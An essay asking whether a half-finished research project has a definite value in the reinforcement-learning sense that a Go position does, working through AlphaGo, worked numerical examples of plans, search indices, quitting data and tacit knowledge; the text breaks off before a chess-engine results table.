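# Whether an unfinished research project has a well-defined value, as a game position does

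## What the value of a Go position is, and what its research counterpart would be

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to occupy or surround more of it than the other. Programs played it poorly for decades, partly because nobody could write down a good rule for telling who was ahead in the middle of a game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that got round this problem. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to nil in 2015, and the next year it beat Lee Sedol, the holder of 18 world titles, four games to one. One part of AlphaGo was a neural network that served as a value function, meaning that it took in a board position and produced a single number estimating how the game would end from there.

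Like a Go player in the middle game, a research group with six months of results and no finding has to judge its prospects and decide whether to go on, change course or stop. Some people do this much better than others. If unfinished projects have values in the same sense as Go positions, a network could learn that judgement roughly as AlphaGo's network learned to judge positions, from many unfinished projects and a record of how each turned out. Otherwise, the same training would still produce a number, but it would be hard to say what the number measured.

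In Dwarkesh Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on DeepMind's early Go networks, gave a practical reason for wanting such a function. An AI agent working on a hard problem may take many thousands of steps before anyone grades its solution, and in the simplest kind of training it learns nothing until then. With a value function, it could conclude after a thousand steps that a direction was unpromising, and training would immediately penalize the decision to go that way. Patel doubted that a network could learn to value the middle of such a path, because there are so many possible paths and a programmer with a wrong idea often goes back and fixes it. Sutskever attributed this doubt to a lack of faith in deep learning. Their disagreement over whether a network can learn the value assumes that there is a definite value to learn.

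### The terms

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and collecting rewards. A state, written s, is everything about a situation at one moment that affects its future. In Go, the state is the stones on the board and whose turn it is. A research state includes a project's results, code and notes, the money and time left, and what its people know.

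A policy, π, is a rule for choosing what to do in each state, and the choice may be partly random. For a project, the continuation policy is whatever person, team or AI system decides and carries out the rest of the work. The return, G, is the total payoff from a given moment on. In AlphaGo, it is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no payoff before the game ends.

The value of a state under a policy is the average return if that policy carries on from there:

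V^π(s) = E[G | the state is s, and π continues]

Here E stands for the average over everything that chance might do. The optimal value is the average return under the best possible continuation:

V*(s) = the largest V^π(s) that any policy π can reach

In a two-player game, "best possible" means best against an opponent who also plays as well as possible. A value function estimates the value of any state, and the estimate may be of either quantity. People often speak of "the value" of a position without saying which they mean.

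### A value that exists whoever plays

In the lecture *AlphaGo and game-playing*, Maddison (2021), one of AlphaGo's designers, works through a game small enough to solve by hand. Black moves first and has two choices. One wins immediately, and the other passes the turn to White, who can then choose between a win for White and a win for Black.

Backward induction finds the value of a position by working back from the end of the game. A finished game needs no judgement, since it is worth +1 if Black has won and −1 if White has. At White's turn, White will take the −1, so that position is worth −1. At Black's turn, the choice is therefore between +1 and −1, and Black takes the +1. The opening position is therefore worth +1, a certain win for Black. This calculation doesn't depend on who is playing.

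Every Go position has an optimal value, because both players see the whole board, one player's win is the other's loss, and every line of play reaches a result. Games can't go on forever because a rule forbids players to recreate an earlier board position. The rules determine each position's value, much as arithmetic determines the trillionth prime number, but nobody has computed it for the full game. Silver and colleagues put the number of legal moves at about 250 per position and the length of a game at about 150 moves, which gives roughly 250^150 sequences to search.

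If both players in Maddison's little game instead toss a coin for every move, White's position is worth 0, the average of −1 and +1. The opening position is worth 1/2, the average of +1 and 0. Black now wins three games in four, rather than every game as under best play. The board and the rules are the same, so the difference comes entirely from how play continues.

### What AlphaGo's value network predicts

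AlphaGo's value network estimated the value of a position under a particular player, as in the coin-tossing case, but the player was far better. Silver and colleagues write that they would ideally have known V*, but in practice they estimated the value under their strongest policy. They first trained a policy network to imitate the moves of human experts, then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. They had the improved policy play both sides of 30 million games, took one position from each game along with the result, and trained the value network to predict the result from the position. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), an economic reading of the program, writes the target as a winning probability with the same policy entered twice, once for each player. This notation is clumsier than "the value of the position", but it makes clear that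 the value depends on the policy both players follow.

The paper sums up the hope in a chain of two approximations:

network's output for s ≈ V^π(s) ≈ V*(s)

The difference between the network's estimate and V^π is ordinary statistical error, which more games or a bigger network will reduce. The difference between V^π and V* comes from using a strong player in place of a perfect one, so a better player will reduce it but more games between the same two players will not. AlphaGo played worse with a value network trained on games by its weaker policy, which only imitated experts. Search also helps: a program that tries many continuations, favours the ones that score well and keeps updating its averages will converge on V* given unlimited time. So in Go there is a way to get from V^π to V*, though it takes an enormous amount of play.

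AlphaGo's handicap games show how far a position's value under perfect play, V*, can differ from its value in practice. The opponent got four free moves at the start, a lead that would almost certainly decide the game against AlphaGo if both sides played perfectly. AlphaGo still won 77% of these games against the program Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi, so the starting position was good for it in practice, and how good depended on the opponent.

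The gap matters less for ordinary positions. The value network also predicted the results of games between human experts better than quick simulated playouts did, although it had not been trained to predict those players. This suggests that strong players tend to win from roughly the same positions. It is much less clear whether capable research groups tend to succeed from the same half-finished projects.

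### Five conditions, and a project that lacks them

Five things make the value of a Go position clear: the board is the whole state, the continuation is either a fixed policy or a defined optimum, play ends, everyone agrees on one payoff, and a program can replay games by the million. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) gave a shorter list of what makes a problem suitable for AI: a huge space of combinations to search, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. The clear objective corresponds to the agreed payoff, and the data or simulator corresponds to the replays. The other conditions mattered less for his examples, such as finding the best Go move or the shape of a protein, because they raise no question about who will finish the work.

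DeepMind's Go project was once unfinished research. In 2014 Maddison was an intern there, designing and training networks with Aja Huang, David Silver and Sutskever. The internship produced a network that chose good moves and played better as its designers increased its layers from three to twelve. The group still had no network that could estimate who was winning. Suppose someone had wanted to put a value on the project at that point.

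A Go player can see nearly the whole state. The rule against repetition makes some moves illegal because of earlier positions, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the later program AlphaGo Zero takes some of the board's history as input for this reason. The project's files would have left out much more of the research state. Sutskever argued that experts can spot good moves in half a second, which is long enough for the brain's visual system but too short for complex reasoning, so a network good at images should be able to spot them too. That argument was part of the research state whether or not anyone had written it down. Nobody yet knew the most important fact, which was whether a network could learn to judge positions at all.

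Hidden facts of this sort are also a problem for V*. To be useful, its definition has to admit only policies that choose based on the evidence available. Otherwise, the best possible continuation of a research project is one that happens to write down the right answer. AlphaGo's finished network, for example, was a file of numbers, and a policy that produced that file on the first morning would have beaten every other policy, from almost any state that included a computer. Nearly all projects would then have the same optimal value. With the restriction, V* must average over the possibilities the evidence leaves open, and two well-informed people can weigh those differently without either having misread the notes.

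How the project would continue was also not settled in 2014. According to Maddison, the results prompted DeepMind to form a big team, and the version that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. If an intern had carried on alone, the project would have followed a different policy, with a different average return. The project got its team because it looked promising, so how promising it looked affected the return it could expect. This doesn't happen in Go, where a player isn't replaced by a stronger one because the position looks good.

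A game of Go ends with a score. The Go project could be said to have ended with the match against Fan Hui, the match against Lee Sedol, or AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Hassabis calls games a stepping stone and then discusses AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which more than two million researchers have used, according to the lecture. If some of AlphaFold's benefits are credited to the Go project, then the project is still producing returns.

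The project also had several kinds of payoff. *JANUS* (2026) describes an AI research agent that judges each proposed experiment separately on three things: how much it should improve on the best result so far, what it should reveal about where to go next, and what new lines of work it might open. DeepMind's first attempt at a value network, trained on human games, would have scored nothing for improvement, because it failed. But it showed that there were too few human games to train on, and the team's next attempt used games that the program played against itself. A better Go program was a clear enough goal for this project, so Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* seems to draw too sharp a contrast with Go when it argues that no reward function tells a scientist what counts as progress and that deciding this is the real work. But DeepMind also got several other things from the project,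 and there was no rule for how much each should count.

The project was run only once from the state the 2014 group started in. Others have since repeated the work, and on the Dwarkesh Podcast the robotics researcher Eric Jang describes KataGo, a 2020 open-source project that cut the computing needed to train a very strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40. But anyone who repeats the work now knows that it can be done, which the 2014 group did not, and so starts from a different state. The original run had a very large return, but a single return is weak evidence about the average, and Maddison recalls that even on the eve of the match with Lee Sedol most people expected AlphaGo to lose every game.

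Researchers can restore many of these conditions by design. Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Investigate Next*, do so for MIRA, an AI agent that repeatedly picks an investigation, hands it to a second agent to carry out, and reads the results. The research state is a stored record of the current product, the evidence so far and the remaining budget. Work ends when the agent decides to stop or reaches a set limit, and the return comes from a score fixed in advance. They define value as V^π, the average remaining return for a given continuation policy and budget, and state that it is not the most that anyone could achieve from that state. When the score is success or failure, this value is a probability of success, the closest research counterpart to a Go program's chance of winning. However, MIRA estimates this value from a selected summary of the record, not the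 complete state.

Anthropic set up something similar in 2026, when nine AI agents worked in parallel on one AI alignment problem, each starting from a different direction and all graded on the same numerical score. It concluded that automated research is already practical where outcomes can be graded this way, and that the bottleneck is now finding measures that agents can improve on without overfitting. Most research projects therefore still need someone to define how their outcomes are scored.

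People disagree about how closely a project must resemble a Go position for its value to mean anything. Some hold that a project has a definite value once someone fixes the plan, budget and payoff, even if that value is hard to estimate. Others hold that the value depends on who continues the project, so the ranking of two projects can reverse when different people take them over. Sceptics hold that nobody can value a project before its results are in, because its worth depends on discoveries that no one can yet describe.

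## The view that a project has a value once the plan, budget and payoff are fixed

If a research group's plan specifies what it will do in every situation that might arise, including when it will give up, then each state of the project leads to the next with some probability. A limited budget guarantees that the work ends, and an agreed payoff assigns a number to every way it can end. The value of the project in its current state s under the plan π, written V^π(s), is the probability-weighted average of these payoffs minus the costs along the way.

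This argument applies to research as well as games, because it holds for any sequence of decisions under uncertainty whose average payoff is finite. MIRA's designers define the value of unfinished research this way, and some philosophers of science use the same kind of average to say when a theory is worth pursuing. On this view, a half-finished project seems to lack a definite value only because people leave out the plan, the budget or the payoff when they ask about it.

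### One project with three values

Suppose a project needs both a lemma (an intermediate mathematical result) and an experiment. The lemma takes one month and has a 20% chance of working out. The experiment takes five months and has a 90% chance. The project pays 20 if both work out and nothing otherwise, and each month of work costs 1.

| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma first, stop if it fails | −1 + 0.2 × (−5 + 0.9 × 20) | 1.6 |
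| Experiment first, stop if it fails | −5 + 0.9 × (−1 + 0.2 × 20) | −2.3 |
| Lemma first, never stop | −6 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 20 | −2.4 |

All three plans have an 18% chance of success, so anyone who judged the project only by that chance would rate them equally. But the work takes two months on average if the group starts with the lemma and is willing to stop, 5.9 months if it starts with the experiment, and six months if it never stops.

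The group's results, notes, money and knowledge are the same in every row of the table, so one research state has three exact values. If these plans and doing nothing are the only choices, the optimal value V* is 1.6. If someone thought of a two-day check that would expose a false lemma, V* would rise, but the three values in the table would not change.

The project is worth starting only because the group can abandon it. Stopping after a failed lemma saves five months in 80% of cases, or four months on average, which raises the project's value from −2.4 to 1.6. When the experiment comes first, the option to abandon saves one month in 10% of cases, which adds only 0.1.

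### Which part to do first

Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, turned this kind of reasoning into working advice. Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, used to do the easy parts of a project first, and would often then reach a hard part that forced him to scrap the whole plan. He recommends starting with whichever part would reveal failure fastest. If a part takes time T and succeeds with probability p, its failure rate is

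λ = ln(1/p) / T

The formula assumes that a failure is equally likely to be discovered in each minute of work. The chance of finishing the part without a failure is then e^(−λT), and setting this equal to p gives the failure rate λ. The rate is 1.6 per month for the lemma and 0.02 for the experiment, so the lemma should clearly come first.

In a closer case, Steinhardt compares a 30-minute task that has a 90% chance of success with a four-hour task that has a 40% chance. If failures show only when a task ends, doing the easy task first saves 24 minutes on average (10% of 240) and doing the hard one first saves 18 (60% of 30), so the easy task should come first. If failures can show at any time, the failure rate is 0.0035 a minute for the easy task and 0.0038 for the hard one, so the hard task should come first by a small margin. A full plan therefore has to state how the group would learn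 of a failure.

Steinhardt reports that he went from making little progress in over a year to finishing a project every four months, but he adds that other changes helped, so this is weak evidence for the formula. His more useful suggestion may be to look for a quick test of each part before doing any part in full, such as downloading a few thousand examples and looking at several by hand before building an entire dataset.

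A popular version of this advice comes from Astro Teller of Google X, a laboratory for ambitious projects. He says that a group trying to get a monkey to recite Shakespeare on top of a pedestal should train the monkey first, because the pedestal is useless without a trained monkey. *Moonshots, Monkeys, and Pedestals*, a preliminary paper by Smirnov, Tsetlin and Zorc (2026), works out when this is right. If the group can try each part only once, it should start with the part that has the highest probability of failure per unit of cost, (1 − p)/c. By this rule, the monkey comes first unless the pedestal is much cheaper to test.

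The answer changes when the group can keep trying. In Steinhardt's formula, the news that may arrive is a failure, so a month without news is encouraging. Smirnov and colleagues assume instead that the news is a success. Each part is either feasible or impossible, a feasible part gets finished at a constant average rate, and the group never gets proof that a part is impossible, so a month without news is discouraging. They prove that the best plan is to stay on one part until it is done or the whole project is no longer worth continuing.

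Suppose there is a 20% chance that the monkey is trainable, in which case training takes ten months on average, and a 90% chance that the pedestal is feasible, in which case building it takes one month on average. Work costs 1 a month and there is no discounting. Their formulas then give these values:

| Reward for success | Monkey first | Pedestal first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.29 | 1.85 |
| 1,000 | 144.8 | 146.2 |

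With the larger reward, the group should start with the easy part, the pedestal. A reward of 1,000 would justify about 31 months of fruitless monkey training before giving up, but only about seven months of fruitless work on the pedestal. If the pedestal is the impossible part, the group loses much less time by trying it first. Smirnov and colleagues prove that for large enough rewards the group should always start with the part that goes faster if it is feasible, and that the chance of feasibility matters only as a tie-breaker. If the pedestal is certain to work, however, the group learns nothing from building it and should train the monkey first.

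So "hardest first" is a rule of thumb that fails in identifiable cases. These failures don't count against the view that projects have values, because we can find the failures only by comparing values.

### What a project is worth, and whether to do it next

A group usually has several projects to choose from, and the one worth most on its own isn't always the best one to start with. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives the example of a firm that wants a cheaper way to make a product and can use only one new process in the end. Developing the alpha process costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Developing the omega process costs 20, takes two periods and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Alpha is also cheaper,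 faster and less risky. Yet developing omega first is worth more (56.3) than developing alpha first (55.9), because the firm would stop searching if omega saved 240 and could still develop alpha if omega failed.

Weitzman found a simple rule for all problems of this type, which economists call Pandora's box problems. Each project is a closed box with an uncertain payoff x and a cost c of finding out what x is. Its reservation price z is the number that solves

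z = −c + β × E[max(x, z)]

where β is the present worth of 1 received when the result comes in. In words, z is the sure payoff that would make the searcher indifferent between taking it now and opening the box first. The rule is to open the box with the highest z, and to stop once the best payoff found so far is higher than every remaining z. The formula gives about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha. Bad outcomes barely matter to z, since the searcher can always fall back on something else, but a small chance of a very large payoff raises it a great deal.

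The Gittins index, named after the statistician John Gittins, extends this idea to projects that go through many stages and may pay out along the way. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe the principle as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. For a closed box without delay, the index is the number G at which the expected gain over G just covers the cost:

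E[max(x − G, 0)] = c

This is Weitzman's reservation price with β = 1. For a project that pays out over time, the index of its current state is the best average payoff it can yield per unit of time, up to a well-chosen stopping point:

G(s) = the largest value, over all stopping rules, of (expected discounted payoff until stopping) / (expected discounted time until stopping)

When the rule applies, the group should work on whichever project has the highest index at that moment. It never has to compare whole schedules of work, because each project's index depends only on that project.

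The lemma project has a value and also an index, which is used to decide which project to try first. When a project either succeeds or fails and there is no discounting, the index is the expected net gain divided by the probability of success, here 1.6/0.18, or about 8.9. Suppose the group also has a routine project that would certainly bring a net gain of 5, and that it can use only one of the two results. The routine project has a higher value, but its index is only 5. Trying the lemma project first and keeping the routine one in reserve yields 1.6 + 0.82 × 5 = 5.7 on average, compared with 5 from the routine project alone. Someone who asks how promising a project is may want to know its value or whether to do it next, and a system trained to predict only the value or only the index would often answer the other question wrongly.

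The index rule assumes that the searcher knows the odds, that the projects are independent, that only one can advance at a time, and that the others do not change while they wait. Weitzman's version also assumes that only the best result counts and that nobody abandons a project halfway. He lists these limits, adds that there can be no new opportunities and no binding deadline, and warns that the rule "does not readily generalize". Most research programmes violate several of these conditions.

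Francetich (2015), in *Managing Multiple Research Projects*, studied a case where the projects aren't independent. A researcher has a conjecture and can look for a proof, look for a counterexample, or pay an assistant so that both searches go on at once. Exactly one search can succeed, so each fruitless month spent on the proof makes a counterexample more likely, and the Gittins index no longer applies. Francetich still derives the best plan. If research is cheap enough, or the researcher patient enough, she may start with the proof alone and later add the search for a counterexample. If research is expensive and she is impatient, she pursues at most one search and quits if it yields nothing. Even without the index, every state of the problem has an expected return. With more than two projects, these returns may still be well defined, but calculating them soon becomes intractable.

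### How researchers judge, and when they quit

Researchers rarely calculate such numbers, but they constantly make judgements that seem to depend on them. *What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste*, an essay by a mathematician, defines mathematical taste as a "learned, partly-tacit predictive model" of which problems, definitions and directions will prove fruitful. A direction is fruitful if it generates more mathematics, connects different areas and lasts. Taste in this sense is a value function, although the person who has it may be unable to explain how it works.

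The essay compares this to chess, where strong players use positional judgement to discard most moves before calculating. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that taught itself chess as well as Go, revived sacrifices that grandmasters had dismissed as unsound, and top players changed their own judgement after studying its games. But a chess player learns the result within hours, while the value of a mathematical direction, as the essay acknowledges, becomes clear only after someone has pursued it. The essay also treats taste as partly personal preference, so two mathematicians could make the same predictions and still rank two directions differently.

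It is hard to test how well researchers make these judgements, because most data on innovation start with patents or published papers and so leave out abandoned ideas. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018) uses an archive that includes them. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a voluntary organization that writes technical standards for the internet, stores every version of every proposal. The study covers 16,091 proposals begun between 1996 and 2009, of which 24% were published. Almost 40% of all the proposals were never revised. Once a proposal had reached its fifth version, the chance that its authors would drop it at any given version was below 10%.

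The economists fitted a model in which each idea is either good, meaning that the organization's members could come to agree on it, or bad. A team starts with a probability p that its idea is good. Each revision of a good idea has a probability b of producing agreement, and a bad idea never gets there. After t fruitless revisions, the probability that the idea is good has fallen to

p(1 − b)^t / [(1 − p) + p(1 − b)^t]

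The team revises again if the expected gain exceeds the cost of its time, and otherwise quits with a payoff of zero. This is again the option to abandon, but the team's belief now changes as it works.

Ganglmair and colleagues estimated p at 0.59 and b at 0.17. At these values, a team that starts out 59% confident should be 36% confident after five fruitless revisions and 18% confident after ten. They measured payoffs by how often later patents cite a published standard, and on this scale they put the burden of the first revision at 2.35 citations and that of the tenth at 1.25. The model implies that only 31% of good ideas reach publication. Teams may be right to drop the others, since even a publishable idea usually has a modest payoff and they have other things to do. But many of the abandoned proposals were still good, so anyone training a value function on this archive would mislabel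 them by treating abandonment as proof of a bad idea.

They also simulated teams that misjudge their own chances. Overconfident teams did much worse than pessimistic ones because they kept revising bad ideas. Pessimistic teams lost some good ideas but kept most of the value. In another simulation, a fixed budget went to either a subsidy for each revision or a prize for publication. The subsidy produced more citations but paid teams to persist with bad ideas. Only the prize raised a project's value net of the authors' time, and only if it was small.

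The model assumes that teams know the odds and respond to them optimally, so it can't test whether people quit at the right moment. It does show that sensible quitting would produce roughly the archive's pattern of many early exits and few late ones. A variant of the model also suggests that the odds depend on the team. The estimated chance of agreement per revision of a good idea rises from 0.24 for authors with no earlier proposals to 0.35 for the most experienced. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how scientific labs allocate their resources, concluded that labs take into account what they would learn from exploring, and that their output and citations would have fallen substantially without it.

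### When the probabilities are guesses

An obvious objection is that the 20% chance for the lemma has no basis. Steinhardt calls his own figures "completely made up", and in practice he sorts probabilities into rough buckets. If the inputs are guesses, they don't seem to justify a figure as precise as 1.6.

A project can have a definite value even if nobody knows it well. Without a plan, the lemma project has no definite value, and more information about the lemma would not give it one, because the value also depends on whether the group will stop if the lemma fails. Once the group has decided to start with the lemma and stop if it fails, the only unknown is q, the lemma's chance of working out. The value is then 13q − 1, which is positive whenever q is above about 8%. Two colleagues who put q at 10% and 30% get values of 0.3 and 2.9, so they disagree about the value but agree that the lemma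 is worth a month.

Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation prices still give the best search plan when the searcher learns the odds along the way, for a large class of rules for updating beliefs.

Even a large archive can leave the estimates uncertain. Ganglmair and colleagues prove that their data fit a range of values of b equally well, each with its own p and costs. To choose among them, they assume that a revision costs the same before and after agreement. Under other assumptions and with other samples, their estimate of p ranges from 0.29 to 0.75. They published the study in a journal in 2025, but the estimates given here come from the working paper's 2019 revision.

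The objection is stronger when directed at what the 20% refers to. The lemma is either true or false, and no chance process will decide which, so the figure must describe either the evidence someone has or how often similar lemmas have worked out. A value function trained on past projects would give the second kind of figure by averaging over similar projects. This average is a definite number, but it depends on which projects count as similar. The plan, budget and payoff therefore fix a value only if the evidence, or the set of comparable projects, used to estimate the probabilities is also fixed.

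The calculation also needs a list of possible endings with a payoff for each. Steinhardt grants that the goal of research is often nebulous, and that the question is frequently how interesting a problem one can solve in a given area, rather than whether one can solve a particular problem. He doesn't think this changes his principles much. That seems right for deciding which part of a project to test first. It is less convincing for estimating the size of the payoff, since the lemma might matter most for a problem that nobody has posed yet, and a better estimate of q would not add that problem to the list.

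## The view that the value belongs to a project together with whoever continues it

The lemma's 20% chance of working out in a month applied to one particular group. Even if the lemma is true, a person who has proved similar results is more likely to find the proof in that month than a newcomer. A plan can specify every decision in advance without determining how well the group will carry it out. Some people therefore think the question "How promising is this project?" is incomplete unless one says who will continue it.

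People who hold this view accept V^π(s), since π already represents whoever does the work, but they object to dropping the π and ranking projects by one number. In *V0*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) keep the dependence on who does the work explicit in a model that predicts whether an AI system will answer a question correctly. The model takes the system's record C on earlier questions as well as the new question s, so they write the value as V(C, s) instead of V(s).

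### Level shifts and rank reversals

Suppose that projects X and Y are both half finished, and that each pays 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A specialist and a generalist have different chances with them:

| Project | Specialist's chance | Specialist's value | Generalist's chance | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Y | 0.2 | 2 | 0.6 | 6 |

For a junior specialist who has half the specialist's chance of success on each project, X is worth 2.5 and Y is worth 1, so X still ranks first. This is a level shift, in which a better team raises every project's value without changing their order. The shift can still affect whether a project is worth continuing. If finishing X costs 3, the specialist should finish it and the junior should stop.

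The generalist should prefer Y, so replacing the specialist with the generalist causes a rank reversal, and no single ranking is right for both. Averaging doesn't help, because the learned ranking would then depend on who did the past projects. If specialists and generalists had each done half of the past projects of each kind, a value function trained on the results would put X at 3 and Y at 4. A specialist who followed it would switch to Y and expect 2 instead of 5. If specialists had done more than 62.5% of the past projects of each kind, the same training would put X first, which is wrong for the generalist.

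The decision is easier for a funder who can choose the teams. Giving X to the specialist and Y to the generalist yields 11 on average, while the opposite assignment yields 3. But the funder needs all four values in the table to compare the two assignments.

### What the files leave out

If good teams were better at everything by the same proportion, changing the team would only cause level shifts. Reversals require advantages that are specific to certain projects. One likely source of such advantages is what people know about their own work but have never written down.

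In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) argued that people know many things they cannot tell. A cyclist knows how to keep her balance but usually can't explain how. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but has to learn to recognize them at the bedside. A pupil has to work out for himself something his teacher could not put into words. Polanyi granted that studies of movement can identify some parts of a skill, but a learner still has to find the knack of putting them together.

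The sociologist Harry Collins looked for this kind of knowledge in physics laboratories. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he followed the spread of a new type of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. He interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later members of five laboratories in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published by then. The laboratories that succeeded had telephoned, visited or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. In two cases, people tried and failed to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up. Yet anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another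 in a few days.

In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins later explained one of the causes. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance (resistance to changes in current) for the laser to work. A circuit diagram doesn't show the required wire length, so someone working from one would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would build a frame to hold it close to the electrode.

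Some of this knowledge could have been written down. Some scientists withheld details from competitors, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article never contains enough for anyone else to repeat the work. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins studied a Russian measurement of sapphire that other laboratories took about 20 years to repeat, and suggested that slightly fuller reports would make such work easier to repeat. But fuller reports can't supply what the builders don't know themselves. One laser builder had four conflicting theories of how his device worked.

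A group that hands over its files therefore hands over only part of the research state. The rest is unavailable to the group that takes over and to any value function whose only input is the files. Such a function would assign the same value to two laboratories with identical papers and equipment, even if one could finish the laser within the week and the other would fail. At best, it could learn the average value across the kinds of laboratory that tend to have such files.

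Unwritten knowledge leads teams to rank projects in opposite orders when it is specific to one kind of project. A group that has built one of these lasers has reason to rank a second laser project above a project in some other field, and an equally able group from that other field has reason to do the opposite. It is uncertain how large this effect is in research generally. Collins chose to study a new experimental technique partly because unwritten knowledge would be easy to see there, and he acknowledged that the case was untypical. In an older field, most researchers will have picked up the same unwritten knowledge during their training, so changing the team may do little more than raise or lower the value of all projects together.

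### Moves that only some people have

A beginner and a champion at Go have the same legal moves in every position. The beginner will overlook most of the good ones, but a program can list every legal move and try each in turn. A research group can take only the steps that someone has thought of and that it has the skills and tools to carry out, and nobody can list the steps that no one has thought of.

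The electrodes for one version of the laser are a small example. The laboratory that designed them supplied equations for their curved shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible, and Collins estimates that it could have saved six months and £2,000 by talking to others. Another British laboratory had filed the electrodes roughly into shape using templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both methods worked well. Any of these laboratories could have bought banister rail, so they differed in whether they thought of using it.

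Who continues a project can affect how it ranks against other projects, as well as how much it is worth. A laboratory stuck on the machining might reasonably have ranked its laser project below everything else it could be doing, while the laboratory with the banister rail had good reason to continue.

### Whether the optimal value removes the problem

The optimal value V* seems to avoid these difficulties because it is defined by the best possible continuation, not by a particular team. If the specialist and the generalist are the only people available, V* is 5 for X and 6 for Y, so Y ranks first. That ranking is useful to a funder who can hire either of them for one project, but it is bad advice for the specialist, who can't continue Y as a generalist would.

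V* also requires a defined set of possible continuations. The rules of Go fix this set, and it stays the same however much players improve. In research, the set grows whenever someone invents a method. For example, a two-day check for false lemmas would have raised the V* of the lemma project.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard has a five-year grant of £1 million to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. As he reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026), Anthropic announced in September that one of its internal models had completed a formal proof before him. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the model worked largely autonomously, took 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. It followed a 1995 account of the original argument, whereas Buzzard is formalizing a more modern one.

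Suppose someone had asked a year earlier for the optimal value, V*, of Buzzard's unfinished project. If the set contained only what his own group could do, the best continuation would have taken years, and V* would still have depended on his group. If it contained whatever anyone in the world could do, V* would have changed as AI systems improved, and Buzzard could not have known V*, because companies don't announce what their unreleased models can do. If it contained every method anyone might ever invent, V* would have stayed fixed but would have been little help in deciding what to do that year.

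The ranking of the project's tasks by value may have changed too, which would not have required any change to Buzzard's files. He had also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Lean's mathematics library and to create a document in which people can explore the modern proof. He thinks Anthropic is unlikely to write that document. If part of the payoff was having a complete, checked proof of the theorem, work towards that goal lost much of its value in September, while the document lost little or none.

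A defender of V* can reply that a group can also choose to look for new methods, so the best continuation should include the right amount of looking. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) models such a search by adding an "explore" action to the standard model of decisions under uncertainty. Each use of it has some probability of revealing an action that the decision-maker didn't know she had. One of the paper's examples is a mathematician looking for new proof techniques.

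In their simplest case, the decision-maker has one known action and knows that exactly one better action exists, but not what it is. Say that the known action pays 1 each time and the unknown one pays 10. If she has not found it yet, her t-th attempt succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1)², so the chances run 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The probability that she still hasn't found it after t attempts is

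(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

This is always more than one half, however long she looks, so her average payoff per step can't exceed 5.5 under any policy. The best value is 1 if the set contains only the action she knows, 10 if it also contains the one she doesn't, and at most 5.5 if she has to discover that action first.

If the chance on the t-th attempt were 1/(t + 1) instead, the probability of still not having found it after t attempts would be 1/(t + 1), which falls to 1% after 99 attempts. Halpern and colleagues prove that if the chances of discovery over endless attempts add up to a finite number, no method of learning can guarantee a result close to the optimum. If the sum is infinite, some method can, though it may take extremely long.

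The defender's reply works in principle. If the chances of discovery are known, there is a best policy that includes looking for new methods, and it has a definite value. But Halpern and colleagues treat these chances as the decision-maker's own subjective probabilities, and two groups with different experience will have different ones. V* for research then depends on whose probabilities are used, though it was meant to be the same for everyone. It is also no longer a fixed target that better play approaches, as it was for AlphaGo.

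### A strong chess engine with a weak partner

Chess positions, like Go positions, have an exact V*, but the best move for a strong player can be the wrong one if a weaker player has to continue. Suppose that after move A the team's chance of winning is 90% if the strong player makes its next move but 40% if the weak player does, because only one reply keeps the advantage and it is hard to find. After move B, the chances are 80% and 70%. A strong player playing alone should choose A. If a coin toss decides who makes the next move, the team should choose B, which gives it a 75% chance of winning, compared with 65% for A.

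*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested this with chess engines. The strong player was Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero that plays far above human level. The weak one was Maia, which imitates human players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. In the "tag team" version of the game, each side has a strong engine and a copy of Maia, and a coin toss before every move decides which of them makes it. The two partners can't consult each other.

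The researchers built three engines to replace Leela as the strong partner. Expector considers who might make the next two moves and picks the move with the highest average chance of winning. Tree searches ahead using Maia's own predictions and evaluations. Attuned is a copy of Leela with further training on games played by teams of Leela and Maia. Each played with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia, and the scores count a draw as half a win:

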